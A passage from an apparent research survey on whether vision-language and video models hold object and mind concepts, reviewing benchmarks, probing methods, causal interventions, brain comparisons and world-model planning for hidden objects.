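|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −12 |

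The models could tell which actors were animate 98% of the time. Treger and Ullman conclude that most of them still failed to infer how those actors would behave, because five of the eight scored between 35% and 53% on animate actors. The last column suggests a more favourable reading for Claude Opus 4.6, which predicted that 37% of animate actors would follow the object, but only 6% of inanimate ones. It leaned strongly towards repeated paths but still treated the two kinds of actor differently. Four of the models made no clear distinction between them, since their differences were within the roughly 14 points that chance alone could produce. The other four did distinguish between them, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did so more sharply than people.

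Even a large difference does not show that a model connects goals with animacy. The pendulum appears only with inanimate actors, so a model could learn to predict a repeated path whenever a pendulum appears. A model could also have learned from text that girls and dogs want things. Luo and Baillargeon's box would be a better test, because only its movement shows that it is an agent. A tester could show a model one video in which a box starts moving by itself and another in which something pushes it, and ask the same question about both.

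### What someone wants and what someone sees

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares how well 37 vision-language models understand intentions and take another's perspective. The intention test has 100 pictures, mostly of ambiguous everyday situations, with questions about what someone is trying to do. The perspective test has 241 questions based on Piaget's three-mountain task, with drinks cans in place of the mountains and a doll looking at them from another side.

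Every model did better than chance on the intentions test, and GPT-4o scored nearly as well as people, but no model did better than chance on the perspective test. Larger models tended to do better on intentions but not on perspective, and a model's score on one test did not predict its score on the other. Both tests come from the CoreCognition benchmark, so the similar gap in o1's scores is not independent evidence. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

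Gao and colleagues suggest that the models understand intentions through general knowledge of how people behave, without simulating anyone's point of view. On this account, a model shown someone holding a watering can beside a drooping plant can infer the intention from the objects alone. But the two tests use different pictures, and everyday scenes are probably more common in the models' training data than dolls looking at cans, so unfamiliarity might explain part of the gap.

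The researchers doubt that poor visual perception explains the failures on perspective tasks. A model that could not make out the pictures would score near chance (29%), but typical scores were only about half that. The models were favouring particular wrong answers, which Gao and colleagues compare to young children's tendency to choose their own view. However, a model that picked the option most like the picture in the question would make the same mistake without having any concept of a view. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, newer models' failures came more often from misjudging directions and layout than from using the wrong viewpoint.

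Asking about intention and perspective in the same picture would remove the difference in familiarity. Suppose a woman is reaching across a kitchen table with a red cup and a blue cup on it. In one photograph, a cereal box hides the red cup from her but not from the camera, and in another it hides the blue one. The tester asks which cup she can see and which she is probably reaching for. A model that guesses from the kitchen alone would give the same answers for both photographs.

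### False beliefs in stories and in videos

In the standard false-belief test, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child being tested has to say where the first person will look for it. Language models have done well on written versions. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written problems as six-year-olds do. This reduces the worry that models pass only because they have seen the same stories in training.

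Small changes to the stories can still mislead a model. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person couldn't see the popcorn. Later work found that many such errors disappear when the story states that people can see through a transparent bag. The models could apparently represent the person's belief but had failed to work out what the person would see.

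Newer models can also use other players' reasoning in games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models play against programs that tried to anticipate the models' moves. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in a game between an employer and an employee and did better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors.

None of this shows that a model can recognise agents and their beliefs in a scene. The games gave the opponent's moves as text, so the model had no agent to see. Written stories state who is present, who leaves and what gets moved, whereas in a video the model has to find the agents, work out who can see what, and remember it.

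Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, presented the same belief problems as video, text or both. In each story, two agents move around three rooms. In one version, an open door lets the first agent see where the second one goes, so its belief is true. In the other, a closed door blocks its view and leaves it with a false belief. The table gives some of the scores in per cent:

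| | Material | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | Video and text | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
| People | Video | 84.6 | 99.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | Video | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | Video | 46.6 | 55.8 | 7.2 |
| People | Text | 98.0 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 14.2 | 100 | 14.2 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Text | 100 | 100 | 100 |

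When GPT-4o was given both video and text, it got every false-belief problem right and almost every true-belief problem wrong. It answered as if the agent had a false belief, whether the door was open or closed. It would have had a perfect score on a test with only false-belief stories.

With video alone, GPT-4o and Doubao's vision model each got exactly one version right in 88 to 89% of pairs. A model that ignores the door and gives the same answer to both versions would always get exactly one right, so the door evidently made little difference to these models' answers. Doubao's text model, given the stories, got both versions right in every pair. The text and vision models are different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video, but it shows that perfect scores on stories can't replace a visual test.

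The video results don't show why the models failed. Each model was given only seven frames of a small grid and may not have detected that a door was closed. Li, Liu and colleagues explained to the human participants, who still got some of the true-belief videos wrong, that closed doors block the agents' view. A fair test would first ask the model whether the door is open and whether the agent can see through it.

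Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Video-Only ToM* that most multimodal tests of beliefs and goals still rely heavily on text, and that scores drop when models get only video. They use EgoToM, a set of questions, such as what the person wearing the camera will do next, about real first-person videos. These videos are more realistic than a grid, but they show the scene from the agent's own position, so a model can answer questions about the wearer's goals and beliefs without working out what someone else in the picture can see.

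## Looking for the concept inside the model

Researchers also study the activity inside models, because a model's answers alone can't show whether it has a concept. For example, the small InternVL model did well on questions where the quantity hadn't changed, but it answered "the same" to almost everything. Qwen 3.8 miscounted objects even though a classifier could predict the right number from its vision encoder.

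Suppose a model has watched someone put a napkin over a cup. Its internal activity could support three claims, each harder to establish than the last:

| Claim about the hidden cup | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The information is there to be read | A probe recovers it from the model's activity in new scenes |
| The model uses the information | Changing that activity changes the model's prediction to match |
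| The information does what the concept does for people | The same change has the right effect on many tasks, such as counting the cups and reaching for one |

Most published work supports only the first claim.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity while leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind is a linear probe. If h₁ to hₙ are the activity levels of n units, it calculates

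s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and classifies the scene as containing a hidden ball if s is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe classifies labelled examples correctly, and researchers then test it on new ones.

Suppose a probe reads three units with weights of 0, 2 and 1, and the constant b is −1. Activity levels of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4 give a score of 1.6, which means a ball. If the second unit's activity drops to 0.3, the score is −0.8, which means no ball. The second unit carries information about the ball, but the probe's calculation doesn't involve any later stage of the model, so those stages may not use that unit.

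A more powerful probe can recover more information from a model, but it may also compute some of that information itself. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports results for three kinds of probe of V-JEPA models on *MVP*, a benchmark of paired, nearly identical videos. Linear probes reached a consistency of 43 to 48%, small neural networks reached 72 to 88%, and probes that could compare moments in time exceeded 93%. A probe that compares moments could detect that a ball has vanished even if the model had only stored what each moment looked like. The stronger probes helped less on IntPhys 2.

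A low score is also hard to interpret because, as *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out, a model may contain information that a linear probe can't read. Using linear probes of V-JEPA 2, Hristov and colleagues could tell possible IntPhys 2 clips from impossible ones only about 58% of the time. About 98% of the time, similar probes correctly identified which of four visual treatments a clip had received. V-JEPA 2 may represent the physics weakly, or in a form that a probe's weighted sum can't pick up.

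In Xie and Alanwar's hidden-ball experiment, a probe trained on the encoder's features almost never detected the boxed ball in the predictor's output. But a probe trained on that output distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from control scenes at least 99% of the time in the mid-sized model. The output therefore contained some trace of the ball, though not in the form that normally represents a ball at that position.

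In other scenes, the encoder itself seems to lose information about the object. When the researchers added a coin to footage of a real open palm, a probe detected it with 75 to 89% accuracy. Once the hand closed, accuracy fell to 56 to 59%, close to guessing.

### From the picture to the answer

In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) used probes to look for the stage where vision-language models lose information about impossible events. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and three families of open models, each in three sizes. The open models saw ten frames of each video and had to say whether the event was plausible. The researchers let them reply freely, compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or had them describe the video before answering.

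On GRASP's physics questions, where people get about 80% right and guessing gets 50%, no model averaged more than 54%. The table compares the models' answers with the probes' accuracy on the same benchmark, in per cent:

| Model family | Models' answers | Probe of the vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | At or below chance | 80.2 (0.5B version) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | Just over 53 (72B version) | 70.8 (7B version) |
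| InternVL 2.5 | Just over 53 (78B version) | 85.0 (78B version) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53.7 | Internal activity not public |

The open models did no better on IntPhys 2, where the best scored about 52%. All of these models are too old for us to infer much about current ones from their scores. The averages also combine very different scores. The biggest InternVL model, for example, got 97.7% right on a test of whether objects need support.

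Poor perception doesn't fully explain the failures. The largest Qwen model averaged 99.7% on GRASP's questions about visible facts when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers. It identified the direction of a rolling ball 99.4% of the time this way, but only 41.7% of the time when it described the video first. The language model evidently had access to the direction, but whether it answered correctly depended on how the researchers asked.

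For their probes, Ballout and colleagues recorded activity at the outputs of the vision encoder and the projector, and at the last layer of the language model after a short prompt and after a detailed one. The detailed prompt explained what would count as impossible, such as a dropped ball that stops in mid-air. They averaged each recording into a single vector per video. Each probe was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 512 units, although they call the probes linear.

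At every stage, the probes were always right about shape and movement, above chance on GRASP's physics videos, and at chance on IntPhys 2. In all nine open models, they detected plausibility more accurately from the vision encoder than from the language model with the detailed prompt. The projector usually lowered accuracy too, but raised it in two of the InternVL models. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder retains cues that the language model fails to use.

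This conclusion rests entirely on GRASP, because on IntPhys 2 the probes found no information about plausibility in the vision encoder that the language model could have lost. The comparison between the probes and the models' answers is also uneven, because a probe learned what counts as implausible in the benchmark from about 3,300 labelled videos, while the models were given no examples. The detailed prompt should have reduced this disadvantage, but it made the activity of every Qwen model less informative.

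The probes also may not have detected anything like an expectation about physics. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL encode each frame separately, so averaging over the frames discards their order. The probes must therefore have relied on what individual frames showed, perhaps a ball hanging in the air in a scene where every such video was labeled "implausible". Training the probes on some scenes and testing them on others would show whether the cue generalizes across scenes.

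The researchers also recorded only the language model's last layer, which mainly prepares its next word, so the information might still be present in the middle layers. They did establish that the encoders captured visible differences between possible and impossible GRASP videos, and that the models mostly failed to use these differences to answer correctly.

### Physics inside video generators

Video diffusion models pose a different problem for a probe. The model's internal activity normally belongs to a video it is generating, whereas the researchers want to know how it represents an existing one. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, solved this by running the noise-removal process backwards. Let z(t) be the state of the video at time t, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is the finished video, and let v be the change that the model predicts at that point. Each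 backward step is

z(t − Δ) = z(t) − Δ × v(z(t), t)

With 100 steps, Δ is 0.01. The researchers recorded the activity of every block of the network during these steps and trained linear probes to classify single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as possible or impossible.

Halfway through the process, probes of the smallest model, Wan, averaged 81.3% across its blocks, compared with 71.4% for one version of V-JEPA 2. Two other diffusion models, CogVideoX and LTX, also did better than V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Probes of the compressed video that the diffusion models receive as input did no better than chance, so the information must arise inside the network. These averages cover several kinds of violation and don't show how well the models represent permanence or solidity in particular.

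The models' activity encoded more than whether a video was plausible. In simulated videos of a thrown ball, a linear formula could recover the ball's starting position from the activity almost perfectly for all three models. It could also recover the starting speed almost perfectly for two of them and somewhat less well for Wan (R² of 0.88).

Diffusion models learn to remove noise, whereas V-JEPA learns to predict missing features, so information about physical plausibility can evidently develop without V-JEPA's kind of training. Garrido and colleagues argue that predicting missing features is sufficient for learning intuitive physics, and the near-chance scores of a pixel predictor had suggested that it might also be necessary.

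But the two studies measure different things. V-JEPA's surprise score came from its own predictions, without any labelled impossible events, whereas Esmati and colleagues trained their probes on 60% of the labelled clips. A diffusion model could contain information about physics and still generate videos in which objects vanish, and the researchers say that such models do generate videos that break the laws their probes can detect. Averaging over blocks also lowers the score of a model whose information is concentrated in a few of them. The result is therefore evidence against the view that only feature predictors learn about physics, but they may still make better use of what they learn.

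Esmati and colleagues also looked for the blocks that influence what Wan generates. They added random noise to the activity of one block at a time while the model generated 180 scenes, then used their probes to judge the resulting videos. Plausibility was easiest to read around block 22 of 30, but noise damaged the videos most when it was added in blocks 3 to 5. One reason may be that damage in an early block spreads through all the later ones.

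*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) similarly finds that linear probes can abruptly start to read physical variables in video encoders at intermediate depth, though speed and acceleration are available earlier.

### Moving a hidden ball

Adding noise to a block disturbs everything it represents. To test whether a model uses a particular piece of information, researchers need to change only that information.

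Researchers could show a model two clips in which a ball rolls behind a wide screen at 10 centimetres per second. At one moment, the ball is 20 centimetres past the screen's left edge in clip A and 40 centimetres past it in clip B. If the screen is lifted two seconds later, the model should predict a ball at 40 centimetres in clip A and 60 in clip B. The researchers could then run clip A again, but replace the activity that seems to encode the ball's position with the corresponding activity from clip B. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention.

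| Prediction for clip A after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ball at 60 cm | The model uses this activity as the ball's position |
| Ball at 40 cm | The model ignores this activity, or has a second copy of the position |
| No ball, or a blur | The swap damaged the prediction |

As a control, researchers can take the activity from a clip in which a ball of another colour is at the same position as in clip A. The prediction should then stay at 40 centimetres. A change would mean that the swapped activity carried information about more than the ball's position.

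Researchers have begun to make changes like this. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* cites work by Alam (2026) that steered a video encoder's physical expectations by shifting its activity along the direction a probe had found.

One successful swap would show that the model uses the ball's position, but not that it calculates with it as a person might expect. The theory of causal abstraction sets a stricter standard. It compares the network with a simpler model of the calculation, which in this example is

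later position = current position + speed × time

Let L be the network and H the simple model. A map τ translates the network's states into positions and speeds, and a second map ω translates each change to the network into a change to the simple model. For every change i in a chosen set, Geiger and colleagues require that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where "Run" means letting the system finish its calculation after the change. In other words, changing the network and translating the result has to give the same answer as making the translated change in the simple model. Changes also have to combine correctly. If researchers set the position to 40 centimetres and the speed to 20 centimetres per second, the network should predict a ball at 80.

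Philosophers have long known that, without restrictions on the translation, almost any physical system can be described as carrying out almost any calculation. Like a very powerful probe, a very flexible translation may therefore supply the structure that researchers believe they have found in the model.

The requirement is also stricter than matching the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that reproduce a network's behavior from explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's own. A model could correctly predict the ball's reappearance by recalling similar clips, without any part of the model corresponding to the ball's hidden position.

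Even a perfect result would cover only the inputs and changes that researchers had tried, and it would not show that the model uses the position for anything besides predicting the picture. If the model does, the same swap should also change where a robot reaches and how the model answers "Where is the ball?" If only the predicted picture changes, the model has a useful tracking mechanism that is more limited than a person's concept of a hidden object.

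### Which features belong together

A model also has to connect the features that belong to the same object, which psychologists call the binding problem. One table might hold a red cup and a blue bowl, and another a blue cup and a red bowl. Separate probes for "red", "blue", "cup" and "bowl" would give the same four answers for both tables. A robot told to take only the red cup has to match each colour to the right shape.

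Object-file theory, by Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs, is one account of how people solve the binding problem. As *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) describes it, the visual system keeps a separate representation of each object a person attends to and updates it continuously. Some networks have a similar structure built in, with a fixed number of slots that can each hold one object. V-JEPA and most vision-language models have no such slots, so any binding has to develop during training.

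Movement could help a network learn what belongs together. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) builds on the observation that the edges of moving regions often match the edges of objects, a cue infants also use. The method groups parts of a video by their movement and treats each group as one object. It then trains a vision network to give parts of the same object similar features. This teaches the network where one object ends and another begins, which is only part of binding. It doesn't guarantee that the features will stay together when the object is hidden.

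Xie and Alanwar's tests of Nvidia's Cosmos suggest that a video model can retain information about an object without tracking where it belongs. In the tests, a box closed over a ball and later opened. They measured how strongly Cosmos predicted that the ball would be inside, and compared this with scenes in which the ball had left the picture just as the box closed. When the box stayed still, the prediction was stronger than in the comparison scene in 97% of 30 scenes after about one second and 87% after about two. When the box moved, the figures were only 53% and 23%.

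The interpretation depended on the comparison. Cosmos also predicted a ball in the moving box more strongly than in a box that had never held one, which looks like memory of the contents. But it predicted a ball there at least as strongly when the ball had rolled out of the picture. Cosmos had apparently retained the information that the scene contained a ball without linking the ball to the box.

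An interchange intervention could test binding more directly. Researchers could swap only the activity that seems to represent the cup's colour, then ask the model about both objects. If that activity is bound to the cup, the model's answer should change from red to blue for the cup and stay the same for the bowl.

### Comparing models with monkeys' brains

Another approach is to compare a model's activity with that of a brain that recognises objects well. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that supports object recognition, while the animals watched 300-millisecond natural videos. The researchers then tested how well the features of various networks predicted the recordings.

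Networks that process still images predicted the early responses fairly well but did much worse on the late ones, about half a second after the video began. Video models predicted the late responses somewhat better.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained decoders, which are probes that process a sequence, to read the direction of an object's movement from natural videos. They then tested these decoders on videos in which random dots replaced the object and its surroundings but moved in the same way. The decoders could still read the direction from the monkeys' neurons, but their accuracy for the video models fell to chance.

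This is a more demanding use of probes than testing them on videos like their training videos. The models' decoders had apparently relied on changes in appearance that usually accompany movement. That finding applies only to the networks tested. The paper describes video models of this sort as trained for tasks such as recognising actions or following objects, and a model trained to predict might do better.

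*Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks* adds a comparison with people. Image and video models judged the position and size of stationary objects about equally well. When the objects moved, people and several video models judged them more accurately, but image models did not. The networks that best matched recordings from the macaques' inferior temporal cortex also came closest to people's pattern of improvement.

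The neural match matters because it went together with human-like behaviour on a separately measured task. But this is a correlation across networks, and those that match the brain better may differ in many other ways. Fitting model features to brain recordings can also hide differences, as in Du and colleagues' comparison with brain scans. The monkeys in Dunnhofer's experiment watched passively, so even the brain recordings show only what information was present, not how the animals used it.

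A mismatch with brain activity doesn't show that a model lacks the concept either, since a robot with a very different representation could still track the right cups. Brain comparisons are most useful when the test event requires the concept, but the monkeys in those recordings didn't have to remember a hidden object.

*GEOPHYS* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It compares electrical activity recorded from people's scalps with a score based on how a model's features change from frame to frame. In the videos, one object goes behind a screen and two come out, or two go behind it and one comes out. The human signal reflects how many objects a person is holding in visual memory. The model's score followed a similar course for much of the video, which the paper presents as evidence of alignment. But while the objects were hidden, the human signal stayed high and the model's score fell towards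 zero.

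## Object concepts in world models used for prediction and planning

A robot that clears a table has to predict what its actions will do before it takes them. In a common method, a planner proposes several sequences of actions, a world model predicts where each would lead, and the planner compares the results with the goal and the effort involved. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence, looks at the scene again and starts over. If sₜ is the robot's representation of the scene at step t, aₜ its action and f the world model, then

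sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so an error at one step carries over to later ones.

### How one missing cup spoils a plan

Suppose a napkin covers a glass cup, and the robot needs somewhere to put a heavy tray. It can set the tray down on the napkin, which takes 1 unit of effort, or carry it to the sideboard, which takes 3. Breaking a cup carries a penalty of 100.

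| Plan | Predicted cost if the model keeps the cup | Predicted cost if the model loses the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Tray on the napkin | 101 | 1 |
| Tray on the sideboard | 3 | 3 |

If a robot's world model loses track of a hidden cup, the planner can crush it because the predicted scene contains no cup for the robot's goal to apply to. The goal itself is not at fault, since the robot's concept of a cup may well include hidden ones.

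Every later step that depends on the cup is then wrong too. The model predicts that the tray will lie flat, that plates will stay put on it, and that the robot will find nothing under the napkin when it later picks it up. Even a small chance of losing an object at each step matters in a long plan. If a model has a 98% chance of keeping a hidden object at each step, its predictions still include the object after 20 steps in 67% of cases, and after 50 steps in 36%.

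Looking at the scene again after each action corrects many errors, but it can't restore a forgotten cup under a napkin, because the new picture still shows only the napkin. The robot has to remember the cup. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, a hidden ball disappeared almost immediately from the predictions of one version of V-JEPA 2.

Errors about solidity similarly cause errors in other predictions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* that a model that lets objects pass through one another can't correctly predict a collision, or what happens when someone removes a support.

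### When a few millimetres decide the outcome

A planner also has to distinguish between actions that differ only slightly, such as putting a cup down just inside the edge of a table or just past the point where it tips. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models on this ability, using 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. Each model generated a video from each picture, and two vision-language models judged what happened. A pair counted as correct only if both videos showed the right outcome.

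| | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, the best video model | 31.3% | 5.3% |
| The same model, told the outcome in advance | 86.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words | 87.3% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring the picture with code | 93.3% | – |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Most video models did worse than guessing because they tended to show the same outcome for both pictures, which guarantees one mistake. Among the pairs that the judges could read clearly, this happened in 72% of the real ones and 89% of the simulated ones. The scoring also counted unclear videos as wrong, which lowered scores further. Two models built for robotics averaged only 8.0% and 6.3%.

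The pictures evidently contained enough information, since a vision-language model could use it. The video models showed the right outcome much more often when the prompt stated it, so their main difficulty was working out what would happen.

FlipTest does not include a planner, and the models predicted from a picture rather than a robot's actions. Most of the real scenes were edited photographs or staged synthetic images, so the right answers depend on how the researchers constructed them rather than on recorded events. But a planner that relied on such a video model would often get the same prediction for a safe placement and a dangerous one. Luo, Yu and colleagues suggest that an agent measure the scene, a simulator calculate the outcome where necessary, and the video model only draw it. The agent would then need the right object concepts, because the simulator can't include a cup that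 the agent has left out.

### Realistic video and correct physics

Physics-IQ tests video models on a wider range of physical events. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* and found that early models, including Sora and Runway, had a severely limited understanding of physics, unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. The best of those models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5%, according to the project page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*.

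The benchmark consists of 66 filmed experiments with solid objects, liquids, heat, light and magnets. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds of a recording or a single frame, and generates the next five seconds. Researchers filmed every experiment twice from three angles. The difference between the two takes shows how much the outcome varies by chance, so a model gets full marks if its video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

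Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear or incorrect descriptions, and that 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Their corrected version scores each video as

score = (p + m₁ + m₂ + m₃) / 4

The three m terms compare where movement happens, where and when it happens, and where and how strongly it happens. Each is the overlap between the generated and real videos, divided by the overlap between the two real takes. If the real takes overlap by 0.60 and the generated and real videos overlap by 0.30, the term is 0.5. The p term is the pixel difference between the two real takes, divided by the pixel difference between the generated and real videos. No term can exceed 1. With all the corrections, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six models.

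The table gives some of the latest scores on the corrected version, in per cent. They come from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), published in September, and *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), published in October:

| Model | From one picture | From video |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a "physical registry", best of ten candidates | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
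| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 32.2 | – |
| Magi-1 | 30.2 | 48.4 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – |

The registry is an added part of the network that holds a forecast of the scene, which a V-JEPA-type model initially supplies. The program used the registry to choose one of ten unfinished videos without seeing the real outcome.

A model could score 45% on Physics-IQ without predicting 45% of events correctly, for example by showing movement in the right places at the wrong times. Physics-IQ is also a weak test of object permanence, because a model may lose few points when a small object never reappears if most of the other movement matches. A model with a high score may still be unable to distinguish close alternatives. Cosmos 3 Super is near the top of this table but got only 13.7% of FlipTest's pairs right.

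Comparing each video with a single recording can also reward blurred predictions. If a ball could roll left or right, a blurred prediction in the middle may score better than a sharp prediction of the wrong side. In *What One Sample Cannot See*, Li and Wang (2026) found that generating videos in only two denoising steps raised CogVideoX's official score by 0.055 but lowered its score by 0.131 on their own measure, which takes account of the range of possible futures. Planning depends on that range because a plan must allow for the chance that a cup will fall, even if it usually doesn't.

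*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the physics in generated videos directly, without reference recordings. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100, so the limited results on Physics-IQ are probably not due only to its scoring method.

### Training a model on object permanence

Zhang and colleagues created WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence) to try to teach video models object permanence. It has 150 scene generators, programs that each produce many versions of one scenario with different colours, lighting, speeds and other details. Each generator supplied 10,000 training clips, or 1.5 million in total, and two more clips for a 300-question test. A model receives the first half of a clip, usually two and a half seconds, and has to generate the rest.

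The researchers trained a model with 16 billion parameters, PWM-WROP, starting from Cosmos 3 Nano. Twenty people then compared pairs of videos from this model and 13 others without knowing which model had made them. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the expected share of comparisons that A wins against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

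PWM-WROP came third overall with a rating of 1,680, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied at 1,724. It came first among the four models that continue a clip directly rather than regenerating or editing it. Grok Imagine came second in that group with a rating of 1,457, so raters should prefer PWM-WROP's video to Grok Imagine's about 78% of the time.

The generators fall into six families, three for permanence and three for solidity:

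| What the model has to continue | PWM-WROP's rank out of 14 |
|---|---|
| An object moves behind a screen | 3 |
| A screen moves in front of still objects | 1 |
| A container hides an object and may move | 3 |
| An object reaches a barrier or opening | 5 |
| An object loses its support | 2 |
| An object hits others | 8 |

As with V-JEPA, permanence seems to have been easier than some kinds of solidity. But each solidity rank is based on only about five or six comparisons per model, so the order within a family is uncertain. The researchers also animated every movement by hand instead of with a physics simulator, which may have made collisions harder to learn accurately.

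Highly ranked models sometimes predicted the wrong outcome. In one scenario, a ball rolls towards a barrier with a hole half as wide as the ball. Both of the top-ranked models showed the ball passing through, while PWM-WROP showed the barrier stopping it. In another, a ball is under the front cup on a turntable, which then turns halfway round. Seedance 2.5, which ranked fourth, turned the cups correctly but showed the ball under the cup that was now at the front. A planner using that prediction would send a robot to the wrong cup. Raters also judged how natural the movement looked and how well it fit the description, so the ratings don't measure object concepts alone.

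The comparison did not include the untrained Cosmos 3 Nano, so it is hard to tell how much the training helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in design could also explain PWM-WROP's lead over the other continuation models. More importantly, the exam uses the same 150 generators as the training data. PWM-WROP had trained on about 10,000 versions of the turntable before it was tested on two more. Its success is good evidence that developers can train this behaviour in familiar scenarios, but it doesn't show that the model has a general concept of a hidden object.

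### Learning from what a child sees

Another approach is to have a model learn about objects from roughly the visual experience a child has, without training on the test tasks. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model, BabyZWM, on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about five months to five years, and another version on 132 hours from one child.

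BabyZWM sees one complete video frame and 10% of another frame from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the few visible patches of the second are useful mainly for showing how the things have moved. The researchers then question the model by changing its input slightly. If Ψ is the predictor, x the original input and x′ the changed one, they examine the difference between

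Ψ(x) and Ψ(x′)

To find the outline of an object such as a cup, researchers move one small patch of it and see what else the model predicts will move. The method, which is close to a test of cohesion, treats the handle and rim as part of the same object if they move with the patch but the table doesn't.

With no labelled examples, BabyZWM could track movement, judge which of two points was farther away and separate objects from their surroundings. It separated objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines. It also scored almost perfectly on most parts of a test in which a hand moves one or two objects. The version trained on one child's recordings did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on them only once and in order of the child's age.

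To compare when the abilities appeared, Aw and colleagues measured how much training each needed to reach 80% of its total improvement. They estimate that the full training run corresponds to about 95 days of waking experience:

| Ability | Share of training | Equivalent waking days |
|---|---|---|
| Judging relative depth | 4.6% | 4 |
| Predicting what a hand does to objects | 8.7% | 8 |
| Tracking movement | 17.4% | 17 |
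| Separating objects | 69.8% | 66 |

The researchers warn that this order partly reflects how difficult the tests are. In the hand test, for instance, the model sees where the hand will end up, and its prediction counts as right if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture is. A rough prediction can therefore pass, which may be why the model did well on this test long before it became good at separating objects. Nobody has yet made a matched comparison with the order in which children acquire these abilities.

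The method also supplies some of the structure, because someone had to decide that moving a patch and seeing what follows is a good way to find an object. Aw and colleagues accept this and suggest that evolution might have built similar procedures into infants, while the knowledge those procedures use comes from experience. Their results therefore count against the view that infants need extensive inborn knowledge of objects, but not against all inborn structure.

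The largest gap for the cup under the napkin is memory, since BabyZWM processes only two frames at a time. Its tests also do not cover object permanence. V-JEPA 2 did poorly on the hand test when trained on the same children's recordings, so the recordings alone do not guarantee success.

*BabyVLM-V2* (2025) adds language to this approach. Its training data combine recordings from a child's point of view with the speech the child heard, and its ten test tasks are based on the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard assessments for young children. A small model trained from scratch did better than GPT-4o on some of the tasks. Unlike BabyZWM, a model trained this way can connect the word "cup" with things it sees, which it must do before people can give it goals in words. But it may also learn about objects from what people say about them, so its answers are less direct evidence of what it learned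 by watching.

### What training on a test does to the test

Passing a test is evidence that a model has a concept to the extent that models with the concept are more likely to pass than models without it. Suppose 90% of models with a concept of hidden objects pass a test, and 20% of models without it do. If the two kinds are equally common, a model that passes has an 82% chance of having the concept. Now suppose developers train all the models on thousands of similar scenes, so that 80% of those without the concept also pass. The chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance before the test.

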